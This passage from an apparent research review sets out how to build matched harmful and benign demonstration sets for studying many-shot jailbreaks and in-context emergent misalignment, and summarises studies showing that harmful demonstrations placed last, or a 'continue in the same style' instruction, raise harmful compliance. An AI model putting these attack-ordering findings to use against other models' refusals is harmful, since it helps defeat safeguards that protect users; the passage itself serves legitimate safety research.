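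The model could recognise harm: when Wang and colleagues asked it directly, it classified at least 99.5% of the requests correctly in each of four datasets. The probe, however, relied on an easier cue. Researchers who start a patching or ablation study from the same two collections could likewise mistake attention heads that track phrasing for heads that track harm.

### The procedure in order

An arm is one condition of the experiment, with its own demonstrations. The steps below build a harmful arm and a benign arm that are as similar as possible except in harmfulness.

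1. Collect harmful requests from several categories and set some aside as a test pool. No test request should appear among the demonstrations, even reworded, because the model could then copy an answer from the prompt. It is safer to take the test pool from a different source.
2. Rewrite each remaining request into a harmless one with the same sentence structure. A language model can do this, as one did for the 1,492 harmful requests in Dai and Patel's study, but a person should read a sample. The request and its rewrite form a pair from here on.
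3. Have one model write all the responses, so that the arms don't differ in authorship. This usually has to be a model whose refusal training someone has removed, since an ordinary chat model would decline half the work. Give the responses in both arms the same harmless feature to learn, such as a one-line summary at the end.
4. Check that every response does what it should. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which built training data for refusal, skipped this check on benign responses in an early version and later kept only those it had verified as non-refusals.
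5. Trim the two members of each pair to equal length, and discard pairs that still differ too much in length or surprisal.
6. Assemble the prompts in parallel. If a harmful demonstration comes fifth in one arm, its benign partner comes fifth in the other. Draw several random orders and use each of them in both arms. Demonstrations near the end of a prompt often have more influence, so an unlucky order can look like an effect of content.
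7. End the prompts in both arms with the same test request, and keep the system prompt and formatting identical to the last character.

The model already answers harmless requests, so the benign demonstrations need the summary line in step 3 to teach it something new. The summary line also lets a researcher measure both kinds of learning from the same demonstrations, using a harmful request to test whether the model has learned to comply and a harmless one to test whether it has learned to add the summary.

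### Topic

If the harmful demonstrations are about drugs and malware and the benign ones are about recipes and holidays, an attention head that processes technical vocabulary will matter more for the harmful set. It will then look like part of a separate mechanism for harm.

Topic is hard to rule out as an explanation even in careful work. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored the weights of several chat models by how much each contributed to harmful answers to AdvBench requests. They then set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights to zero, sparing those that mattered for Alpaca. This greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks and left most benign abilities largely intact. The result is evidence for separate components, but it concerns how models produce harmful answers, not how they learn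 to produce them from demonstrations.

A single narrow topic can't explain that result, because pruning weights found using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. But the pruned models also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often. Orgad and colleagues think their account predicts this spillover, since the affected subjects are close to those that models learn to refuse. It could also mean that some of the weights respond to sensitive subjects in general. Harmless requests about the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones would be a better comparison than Alpaca.

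A researcher can measure the difference in topic by sorting all the requests into a fixed list of subjects and comparing the counts in the two arms. Matching the arms is harder, because the obvious ways of rewriting a request preserve different things. Replacing the weapon in a request with bread keeps the rest of the wording but changes the topic. *Safety for Whom?* uses the same topic for both prompts but changes the kind of request, with the benign prompt asking for facts or history and the harmful one for something like propaganda or incitement.

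In some categories of harm, a harmful request and a benign one can match in both topic and wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) uses templates such as a request for someone's phone number, where the harm depends on whose number it is. Such requests make the best pairs because changing the target removes the harm and leaves the topic and wording almost the same.

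Another option is to keep the requests identical and change only the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) did this for fine-tuning. Twelve of its thirteen harmful training sets had a control with the same prompts and good answers. Training on the controls produced almost no misalignment, so the prompts alone didn't cause it. An in-context version would pair the same medical questions with dangerous advice in one arm and sound advice in the other. That matches topic exactly, but giving bad advice to an innocent question is a different behaviour from answering a request the model would normally refuse, so this works better as a second comparison than as a replacement for the main one.

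### Style

Harmful requests in standard collections often share sentence patterns. If the harmful demonstrations are more repetitive than the benign ones, induction heads will have more patterns to continue. They will then matter more in the harmful set because of the repetition rather than the harmful content.

Researchers can detect much of this with simple counts of commands and questions, punctuation, and how often the most common openings recur. Rewriting requests with the same sentence structure removes most of the difference between them, and using a single author for the responses removes most of the difference there. Some differences may remain, though. For example, a model may explain a crime in a bulleted list and a hobby in paragraphs, in which case the researcher has to ask for the same layout in both sets.

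Formatting outside the demonstrations matters too. David and Fomin (*Prompted to Discriminate*, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and tested how well probes detected malicious requests from datasets they weren't trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign improved detection by 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. An instruction to classify it as A or B, without explaining the labels, improved detection by 3.6 points. Format alone can therefore change how clearly a model's activations separate malicious requests from benign ones, so a stray heading or separator in one arm could create a difference that looks like an effect of harmful content.

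### Length

At each token, an attention head divides a fixed total of attention among that token and the ones before it. Longer demonstrations therefore leave less attention for each token on average, and they put early demonstrations further from the test request. A head that works well only over short distances would seem to specialise in whichever set, harmful or benign, had the shorter demonstrations.

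Raw responses to harmful and benign prompts often differ in length. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a safety training method, two series of reasoning models wrote their own training responses, and both wrote consistently longer responses to benign prompts than to harmful ones. Researchers should count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because texts with equal word counts can have different token counts. They should also count requests and responses separately, since a long request with a short answer can have the same total as a short request with a long answer.

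How closely the sets must match depends on the test. For comparing outputs, a small difference in length is acceptable. Liu and colleagues, for example, matched their safe texts to harmful ones within two words. Patching often moves activations position by position, so the positions should line up exactly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has the closest match, with two 45-token prompts that differ only in two labels near the end. Harmful and benign answers written in full sentences can't match that closely, but they can have the same number of tokens, with each request and response starting at the same position.

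Matching the length of the harmful and benign sets doesn't remove the effect of length itself. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found in *When Refusals Fail* that long unrelated context can change how often a model refuses, so the experiment also needs an arm with filler of equal length. Ordinary prose, such as fiction, is better filler than random tokens. In their tests on GPT-4.1-nano, random tokens reduced performance on harmful tasks more than prose did, and a model with impaired performance is a poor baseline for refusal. The filler should go where the demonstrations would, before the test request, and should contain no requests with answers, because these would act as demonstrations.

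The difference between an empty prompt and filler is the effect of length. The difference between filler and the benign arm is the added effect of seeing an assistant answer questions, and any further difference between the benign and harmful arms can be attributed to harm. Each prompt length needs its own set of comparisons, because 8 demonstrations and 128 demonstrations need different amounts of filler.

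### Fit to the training distribution

Harmful text may also be less familiar to the model than everyday text. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) found that, across a wide range of tasks, prompts worked better when the model gave their wording a higher probability. In a theoretical analysis, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), the success of in-context learning also depends partly on the distance between the test prompt and the prompts seen in pretraining. A model might rely more on copying from the prompt, and less on what it already knows, when the text is unfamiliar. Copying heads would then matter more in the harmful arm, but any unfamiliar text would have the same effect.

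The usual measure is surprisal per token. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$s = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the tested model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and $e^s$ is the perplexity. A surprisal of 2.3 nats means that the average token had a probability of about one in ten. The probabilities have to come from the tested model, since another model's training will have made different texts familiar.

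Researchers should measure the surprisal of each demonstration alone, in the chat format, rather than inside the long prompt, where surprisal falls as the model learns from earlier demonstrations. That fall is part of what the experiment measures, so matching on it would hide some of the effect.

Exact equality is impossible, so researchers accept pairs whose members differ by no more than a set amount, such as 0.2 nats. Discarding every pair that exceeds this limit is wasteful. Researchers can keep many of the harmful requests in those pairs by writing five or ten harmless versions of each and choosing the closest one.

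Surprisal is harder to match than length because a refusal-trained model gives a low probability to a helpful answer to a harmful request. Some of the surprisal therefore comes from the tendency to refuse, which the demonstrations have to override. If a researcher removed the whole difference in surprisal between the two sets, the remaining harmful requests would be ones that the model barely refuses. A partial solution is to score the request, the first few tokens of the response and the rest of the response separately. Most of the surprisal due to compliance should fall on the first few tokens, because the later ones continue an answer that has already begun. The researcher can then match the requests and the later tokens, and report the difference in the first few tokens without trying to remove it.

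A third arm controls for any difference in familiarity that remains after matching. It uses unusual but harmless text, such as questions about obscure crafts written in antique English, with the same average surprisal as the harmful demonstrations and the same summary line to learn. If ablating a head weakens learning of the summary in the harmful and unusual arms but not in the ordinary benign arm, the head probably processes unfamiliar text. If ablation weakens learning only in the harmful arm, unfamiliarity is a much weaker explanation.

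### Crossing requests with responses

A harmful demonstration combines a harmful request with a compliant response. A researcher can separate these two factors by pairing both harmful and benign requests with both compliance and refusal.

| | Compliant response | Refusing response |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Goes against the model's habit | Fits the habit |
| **Benign request** | Fits the habit | Goes against the habit |

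A head that matters in both cells of the top row probably responds to the subject. One that matters whenever the assistant complies is probably involved in compliance. Harmful compliance and refusal of harmless requests both contradict the model's training, so a head that matters in those two cells is more likely to be involved in overriding habits. Refusals of harmless requests can therefore serve the same purpose as flipped labels, with the advantage that they use the same matched requests as the rest of the experiment. Only a head that matters for harmful compliance and in no other cell is a good candidate for a mechanism specific to harmful learning.

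The cells also differ in how much they reveal about the rule. A polite answer to a harmless question fits both "answer everything" and "answer only harmless requests", whereas an answer to a harmful question fits only the first. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested the effect of this ambiguity on two harmless tasks. It changed only whether the demonstrations identified the rule, keeping the template, the test questions and the number of demonstrations the same. Accuracy was consistently higher when they did, and the gap generally grew with more demonstrations. Harmful demonstrations may therefore change behaviour more than benign ones partly because they are more informative. The summary line helps because it is equally clear in every cell.

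The refusing cells need extra work because models refuse in set phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of the responses they collected from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to harmful instructions began with the same four words. For normal instructions, the most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of responses. A prompt with 64 nearly identical refusals gives induction heads far more repeated text to copy than one with 64 different answers.

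Stock refusals can also be improbable text. Zhang and colleagues measured training loss, which is higher for less probable responses, on a Llama-3-8B model. The loss was 6.74 for a fixed refusal, 7.09 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 1.23 for safe responses written for each prompt. A chat model that has learned the stock phrase would presumably give it a much higher probability, which is another reason to measure surprisal on the model being tested. For the crossed design, every refusal should be specific to its request, include an explanation in varied wording and be as long as the compliant answer.

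Someone also has to check whether each response complies with its prompt, because a response can be labelled harmful without complying. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) classified 1,250 responses by whether the prompt and the response were harmful. Many of the responses labelled harmful in the hate category were rebuttals that engaged with the hateful framing. In the crossed design, such rebuttals belong with the refusals, but an automatic harm filter could put them in the wrong cell.

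### Checking the finished sets

Once the sets are complete, a simple classifier that uses only surface features should be unable to tell the harmful set from the benign one. This check would have exposed the problem with the harm probes. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same kinds of data as the probes. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. If word counts can do nearly as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that it has detected a representation of harm inside the model.

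Research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, had the same problem. *SoK* (2024) trained a classifier on word counts alone, without using the language model. In every collection the paper examined that researchers had assembled after the model's training, the classifier separated training texts from other texts significantly better than chance. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) compared a similar classifier with the best published attacks. On one collection of research papers, the classifier had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.753 and the attack had 0.745. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random text from one set above a random text from the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

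It helps to train two classifiers to distinguish harmful demonstrations from benign ones. The first uses only features that shouldn't indicate harm, such as punctuation, layout, sentence length and common words like "the" and "how". Its AUC should be close to 0.5. The second uses every word and will nearly always beat chance, because some words name the harm. Its most predictive words still show how the sets differ. If they are the names of weapons, the sets differ in topic or harm, but if they are words like "develop", "guide" and "steps", the sets still differ in style after matching.

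The classifier needs to be tested on data it hasn't trained on, since with enough words it can always find some that happen to separate the training examples. *Blind Baselines* trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the other 20%. Both members of a matched pair should go into the same portion. Otherwise the classifier learns to associate a sentence pattern with the harmful arm, then misclassifies the benign partner, which has the same pattern. The AUC can then fall below 0.5 and hide a real difference.

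A small test can also pass by luck. With 100 demonstrations from each arm, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so the result could be 0.50 even when something separates the sets, or 0.57 when nothing does. Rotating the test portion through 300 pairs lowers the standard error to about 0.024. To claim that the sets match, the researcher should show that the whole confidence interval lies inside a margin set in advance.

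Checks on internal activations need more thought. Son and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful requests and unanswerable questions in the same way, and worried that shared templates might make the two kinds of prompt look alike inside the model. They reasoned that if templates were responsible, harmless controls with the same templates should be at least as similar to each other. The controls were more similar at every layer (0.938 against 0.898 for the refusal prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct). This is what we would expect if templates were responsible, but Son and colleagues concluded that they weren't.

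They then got more convincing evidence by subtracting each control's activation from that of its refusal partner, which cancels much of what the two have in common, including the template. The average differences for the two kinds of refusal still pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities that peaked between 0.70 and 0.79 depending on the model. Matched pairs of demonstrations allow the same subtraction.

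### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has eight pairs and accepts a pair if its shorter member is at least 90% as long as the longer one and the two members' surprisals differ by at most 0.20 nats per token.

| Pair | Tokens, harmful | Tokens, benign | Surprisal, harmful | Surprisal, benign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 190 | 2.41 | 2.30 | Kept |
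| 2 | 164 | 171 | 2.65 | 2.49 | Kept |
| 3 | 140 | 214 | 2.52 | 2.38 | Discarded: length |
| 4 | 205 | 198 | 2.28 | 2.35 | Kept |
| 5 | 176 | 183 | 3.10 | 2.21 | Discarded: surprisal |
| 6 | 158 | 166 | 2.57 | 2.44 | Kept |
| 7 | 149 | 205 | 2.96 | 2.18 | Discarded: both |
| 8 | 191 | 187 | 2.47 | 2.41 | Kept |
| **Mean before matching** | 171 | 189 | 2.62 | 2.35 | 8 pairs |
| **Mean after matching** | 180 | 182 | 2.48 | 2.40 | 5 pairs |

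The gap in length falls from about 19 tokens to 2, and trimming the longer member of each remaining pair removes the rest. The researcher could have trimmed pair 3 as well, but that would have paired a complete harmful answer with a benign one missing a third of its text. Trimming changes the average surprisal, so the scores need recalculating afterwards.

The gap in surprisal falls from 0.27 nats per token to 0.08, but the harmful member is still more surprising in four of the five pairs. Over 180 tokens, a gap of 0.08 adds up to about 14 nats, which makes a typical harmful demonstration roughly a million times less probable than its partner. A band limits the size of the difference within each pair, but the differences can still all have the same sign. The researcher should therefore also limit the average difference, and choose among several harmless rewrites until the set meets that limit.

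Discarding pairs also changed the harmful set. Pairs 5 and 7 contained its two most surprising demonstrations, and without them its mean surprisal fell from 2.62 to 2.48. Writing new, equally unusual benign partners for those two harmful requests would have kept them in the experiment.

### What matching cannot remove

Harm depends partly on topic. A request for someone's phone number can become harmless when the target changes, but for some weapons, almost any request detailed enough to resemble the original would still be harmful. A clearly safe rewrite then has to change the subject, so the harmful and benign sets differ in topic again. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a related limit when it reworded prompts to change a model's reason for refusing while keeping the topic the same. Rewording could not produce some reasons, and the paper suggests that a model that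 recognises a request as harmful will keep refusing it on safety grounds however it is phrased.

Tight matching may also leave pairs that are unlike real attacks. Son and colleagues started with 384 pairs of prompts when building their controls. Automated checks on the controls left 269 complete sets, and requiring all six of their models to refuse and answer as intended left 213 clear cases, or 55% of the original number. A demonstration pool filtered in the same way would favour requests whose harm depends on one replaceable detail, written in familiar language and answered at average length. A many-shot jailbreak has no such restrictions, and its most effective demonstrations may be among those that the matching removed.

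It is therefore worth also running the main experiments on an unmatched set of ordinary harmful demonstrations. If a head matters for harmful learning in both sets, the finding is unlikely to depend on style or on the filtering. A head that matters only in the unmatched set may be responding to one of the four confounds, or to a kind of harm that has no harmless counterpart. Adding the discarded pairs back in groups, first those rejected for length and then those rejected for surprisal, can help distinguish these explanations.

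## Testing on outputs what the demonstrations teach

Once the matched demonstrations are ready, the easiest experiment is to run the prompts and record what the model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this behavioural analysis. Behavioural analysis studies only inputs and outputs, while mechanistic analysis examines the computation between them. Output tests should come first because they show which differences between harmful and benign in-context learning need an internal explanation. If every change in the prompt affects both kinds of learning in the same way, there may be no difference to look for inside the model.

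Neuroscientists have also debated whether to study behaviour before mechanisms. *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026) summarises an influential review in which Krakauer and colleagues argued that researchers should analyse behaviour thoroughly before they look for its mechanism. In one of Froemke's examples, researchers bred prairie voles without the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone long linked to pair bonding. After five days with a partner, these voles preferred that partner, as ordinary voles do. After six hours, only the ordinary voles showed the preference. Researchers who ran only the five-day test could have concluded that the receptor was irrelevant. Similarly, measuring the compliance rate at only one prompt length could miss a difference between harmful and benign learning.

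Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like failures in AI systems, that claims about behaviour and causal mechanisms need different kinds of evidence. Two studies from 2026 show how much behavioural evidence can establish.

### Mixing benign and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel put two kinds of demonstration into the same prompt. In both, the assistant gives a helpful answer, but the request is harmless in one and harmful in the other. The prompt ends with a new harmful request, and the outcome is whether the model complies. If $N_b$ is the number of benign demonstrations and $N_h$ the number of harmful ones, their three hypotheses differ in which numbers determine the probability of compliance, $P$:

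- **Total count:** $P = f(N_b + N_h)$. The model learns that the assistant answers requests, and the kind of request makes no difference.
- **Harmful count:** $P = f(N_h)$. Only the harmful demonstrations teach the model anything new.
- **Joint count:** $P = f(N_b, N_h)$. Both kinds matter, but not equally. Benign demonstrations may raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

These hypotheses are about what the model learns from its prompt, so they don't correspond one-to-one with the hypotheses of one mechanism, a refusal gate, or two mechanisms.

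The test set had 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Dai and Patel ran each request with two random draws of demonstrations, which gave 2,808 responses per condition. They tested four open models. Without demonstrations, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of the requests, OLMo-3.1-32B with 15.7%, Gemma-4-31B with 22.4% and Llama-3.1-8B with 33.8%.

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the total number of demonstrations and varied the harmful share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. If only the total matters, compliance should be the same at all five shares. A chi-squared test measures how far the observed counts depart from that. For compliant responses and refusals at each share, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. They repeated the test for totals of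 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations, and divided the usual 5% significance threshold by six to allow for the six tests.

The total-count prediction failed at every total for Llama, OLMo and Gemma, generally because compliance rose with the harmful share. It also failed at four of the six totals for GPT-OSS, although that model's compliance stayed low throughout. When Dai and Patel replaced the benign demonstrations, which were general chat, with harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, GPT-OSS's compliance no longer differed significantly across shares at any total. Their conclusion that all four models distinguish benign from harmful demonstrations therefore holds for only three models with the better-matched set. GPT-OSS responded so little to either kind of demonstration that there was almost no effect for the test to detect.

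Rejecting the total-count hypothesis doesn't show that benign demonstrations have any effect. With a fixed total, a higher harmful share means more harmful demonstrations, so compliance would also rise if only those mattered. Dai and Patel therefore held the harmful number at 8, 16 or 32, added benign demonstrations, and fitted a logistic model:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\ln(N_h+1) + \beta_2\ln(N_b+1)$$

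The left side is the log-odds of compliance. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_2$, is zero if only harmful demonstrations matter, negative under dilution and positive under amplification. For each coefficient, the last column of the table shows what would happen to a compliance rate of 50% if the prompt went from 0 to 31 benign demonstrations, which multiplies $N_b + 1$ by 32.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | p-value | A rate of 50% would become |
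|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | below 0.001 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | below 0.001 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.11 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 0.011 | 53% |

Benign demonstrations substantially diluted the attack in Llama and Gemma. In GPT-OSS they amplified it, but the effect is tiny, though statistically significant. At a compliance rate near 10%, which is typical for that model, 31 benign demonstrations would add about one percentage point.

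Because the coefficient for benign demonstrations isn't significant for OLMo, Dai and Patel conclude that only the harmful count matters. Nonsignificance alone is weak evidence for that, but the estimate is precise enough to support the conclusion that the benign count matters little. The reported p-value implies a 90% confidence interval from about −0.024 to 0, so 31 benign demonstrations would lower a rate of 50% by about 2 points at most. This calculation treats the roughly 42,000 responses as independent, and accounting for repeated requests could widen the interval.

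### Benign content or a longer prompt

Dai and Patel suggest that benign demonstrations reinforce Llama and Gemma's role as a helpful and harmless assistant. But each added demonstration also lengthens the prompt, and their experiment did not include neutral filler to separate the two effects.

In an appendix, Dai and Patel repeat only the total-count test with two other sources of benign demonstrations, the matched rewrites and a set of harmless requests that sound unsafe. They say that the results rule out length and topic as explanations. This is reasonable for the total-count test, which keeps the number of demonstrations fixed and, with the rewrites, keeps their length and sentence structure similar. But the coefficients in the table come from general chat alone, and from prompts that got longer as benign demonstrations were added. The evidence that models treat the two kinds of demonstration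 differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that benign ones reduce compliance because of their content.

Length is a serious alternative explanation because it can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model. Hadeliya and colleagues gave models harmful tasks and added random tokens after the instructions. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell well below its starting level of about 80%. A length effect could therefore look like dilution in one model and amplification in another.

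In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a conflicting result for Llama models. Harmless questions and answers raised harmful compliance at least as much as harmful ones did, and meaningless filler text could raise it too. Their prompts also gave the model a secret role, so the result isn't directly comparable with Dai and Patel's. The result does show that the effect of benign demonstrations can depend on the rest of the prompt.

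Some evidence does favour content over length. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models to name the institution that most deserved some negative verdict, such as the worst of its kind. In one condition the request came alone, and in another it came after the model had answered a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution. This benign exchange lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. It added very little text, so length is an unlikely cause. But the requests were for opinions, not dangerous help, and the prompts contained no harmful demonstrations to dilute.

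A better test would hold the total length constant. The researcher could put 32 harmful demonstrations at the end of every prompt and fill the space before them with benign demonstrations (the matched rewrites), ordinary prose or a mixture of the two. If compliance is lower with benign demonstrations than with prose, the content of the benign demonstrations matters. If compliance is the same, length probably caused the dilution that Dai and Patel found.

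### The effect of training stage

The influence of benign demonstrations can also change during training. They raised OLMo's harmful compliance only at the supervised checkpoint, where Dai and Patel estimated $\beta_2$ at +0.092, enough for 31 benign demonstrations to raise a compliance rate from 50% to about 58%. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After this stage, $\beta_2$ was −0.011 and no longer significant, and it was almost the same in the final model.

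This comparison uses identical prompts, so length alone can't explain why benign demonstrations raise compliance at one checkpoint and not at the next, although the extra training could have changed how the model responds to long prompts. The result fits a model that at first ties refusal to general cooperativeness, so that any friendly exchange weakens refusal, and later learns to separate the two. Dai and Patel say it is an open question whether the model's internal representations separate in this way.

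It is less clear that the preference optimisation method itself made the difference, because the two training stages use different data as well as different objectives. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, show how important the data can be. They measured how often a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning. In part of the preference data, a large Qwen model had written the preferred response in each pair and a very small one had written the rejected response. Training on those pairs raised the rate to 35%, while using the same method on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

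Preference optimisation can make a model less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested direct harmful requests on OLMo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. Preference optimisation increased the share of unsafe answers in both main versions of the model, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. A training stage could therefore make a model less responsive to benign demonstrations but more willing to answer harmful requests that come without demonstrations. To find out what removed the benign effect in the larger model, someone would have to repeat the preference stage with different data and estimate $\beta_2$ each time.

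### Order

In their main experiments, Dai and Patel put the benign demonstrations first and the harmful ones last. They also tried other orders with 64 demonstrations. When half were harmful, compliance in Llama, OLMo and Gemma was highest with the harmful demonstrations last, lower with the two kinds alternating or shuffled, and lowest with the harmful ones at the beginning or in the middle. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. GPT-OSS showed no meaningful order effect.

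This result helps to interpret the dilution. The added benign demonstrations came first, so the harmful ones stayed next to the test request, where they have the most influence. The dilution therefore wasn't caused by benign demonstrations pushing the harmful ones further from the request.

The order effect could also help compare harmful and benign learning, since both should respond alike to order under the one-mechanism hypothesis. Dai and Patel measured it only for compliance. Researchers could measure it for benign learning by adding a harmless feature, such as a fixed opening word, to only the first half of the demonstrations in some prompts and only the last half in others. If the model copies the opening much more often when it appears in the last half, benign learning also favors recent examples. If this preference were much stronger in one kind of learning than in the other, that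 would count against the one-mechanism hypothesis, provided that neither the compliance rate nor the copying rate was close to its floor or ceiling.

### Benign learning inside a harmful prompt

Dai and Patel did use a harmless opening in another experiment. They began every response in the demonstrations with the same phrase, either a neutral label ("Answer:") or a cheerful offer to help, and checked whether the model used it when responding to a harmful request.

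This measures benign in-context learning inside a harmful prompt. The label is harmless, and a model would rarely begin with it unless the demonstrations taught it to. As with the one-line summary in the matched sets, one prompt teaches both behaviours, which removes differences in length, topic and familiarity. It also shows whether the model learned anything from the demonstrations when it refused.

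With 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations, 86.9% of Llama's refusals began with the neutral label. Gemma's refusals almost never copied either opening. Dai and Patel infer that when Gemma refuses, the refusal overrides everything the model has learned from the prompt.

The evidence for that inference is weaker than it looks. Gemma used the neutral label in at most 2.9% of its responses across the mixtures tested, so we can learn little about refusal from the label's absence in refusals. Gemma copied the cheerful offer more often, in 52.1% of compliant responses but only 0.1% of refusals. But an offer to help contradicts a refusal, so a model might leave it out just because it would make no sense there. A fair test needs a feature that Gemma readily learns and that suits both kinds of response, such as a particular closing line.

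Dai and Patel also argue that copying the format and complying are independent behaviours in Llama. As the harmful share of the 64 demonstrations rose from 25% to 75%, the model copied the neutral label 86% to 92% of the time. In separate prompts without the label, compliance rose from 10.5 points below its level with no demonstrations to 17.0 points above it. However, all 64 demonstrations always contained the label, while the number showing harmful compliance rose from 16 to 48. A single mechanism that learned each behaviour according to how many demonstrations showed it would produce much the same result. To show independence, the experiment would also have to vary how many demonstrations contain the label and keep the copying rate well below 100%.

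The chosen phrase can itself change compliance. The cheerful offer raised it by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Researchers who use a format to track benign learning should therefore run the same prompts without it and check that compliance stays the same.

### The same harmful text as an example or as a document

Dai and Patel varied the content of the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues instead kept the harmful answers fixed and varied how the prompt presented them.

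Liu and colleagues studied a different form of harmful in-context learning. Afonin and colleagues had found earlier that a few examples of bad advice on one narrow subject could make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this leaves open whether the model changes because it has read harmful text or because it is continuing a pattern of behaviour set by the prompt.

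To separate these, Liu and colleagues put eight pieces of reckless financial advice at a time in the prompt, either as demonstrations or as documents. The demonstrations showed the advice as an assistant's answers to users' questions. The documents presented the same answers word for word as reference material to consult, without the questions. The model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. They repeated this with ten separate sets of financial advice and ten sets of advice about extreme sports.

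When financial advice appeared as demonstrations, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when the same advice appeared as documents. The gap was 30.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 20 to 41) for financial advice and 31.6 points for sports. All ten sets in each subject showed a gap in the same direction. On the 35 questions furthest from finance, physical risk and similar subjects, the gaps were still 27.4 and 30.0 points.

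Measurement error is unlikely to explain differences this large. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of responses with different judges and cut-offs and got misalignment rates between 3.7% and 12.9%, so the choice of judge can matter a great deal for small effects. But in Liu and colleagues' main human audit, raters marked 31.3% of the responses to financial demonstrations as misaligned and none of the responses to financial documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% for demonstrations and 1.3% for documents.

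Removing the questions could still have mattered, so Liu and colleagues changed the format in smaller steps. When they restored the question-and-answer layout but labelled the exchanges as bad examples or as other people's cases, the misalignment rates were only 0% and 0.8%, respectively. Presenting the advice as a log of an assistant's replies gave 3.9%. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised this to 52.3%, and the same instruction raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%. The model therefore needed some indication that it should continue the behaviour, which demonstrations in an ordinary prompt provide implicitly.

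A further experiment tested whether the instruction to continue was enough on its own to produce misaligned answers. It paired both harmful and safe documents, matched in length, with either neutral wording or the instruction. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the 35 unrelated questions.

| Documents | Finance, neutral | Finance, continue | Sports, neutral | Sports, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
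| **Harmful** | 0% | 54.3% | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| **Safe** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Misalignment required both harmful content and a reason to continue it. With 70 responses per cell, a 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, still far below 54.3%.

The table is weaker evidence about in-context learning than the 30-point gap because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern. A model that obeys instructions would copy harmful advice when told to continue harmful advice, and safe advice when told to continue safe advice. The comparison between plain demonstrations and plain documents doesn't depend on such an instruction, so it is the better starting point for work on mechanisms.

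The apparent source of the text also mattered in one model, even when the words and their order were the same. xAI's Grok 4.1 continued the financial advice in 35.2% of responses when it appeared as the model's own past replies, but in only 1.0% when it appeared as output from a software tool. Gemini continued the harmful pattern about equally often in both cases.

### The best effects are in closed models

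Gemini and Grok showed the clearest gaps between demonstrations and documents, but they are closed models, so outsiders can't access their activations to study the mechanism by patching or removing attention heads. Most of the open models showed little or no gap. Liu and colleagues tested several Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and none had a consistent gap, even with 128 demonstrations. Most refused or became incoherent. The closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also showed no gap in a smaller test, so not all commercial models show the effect.

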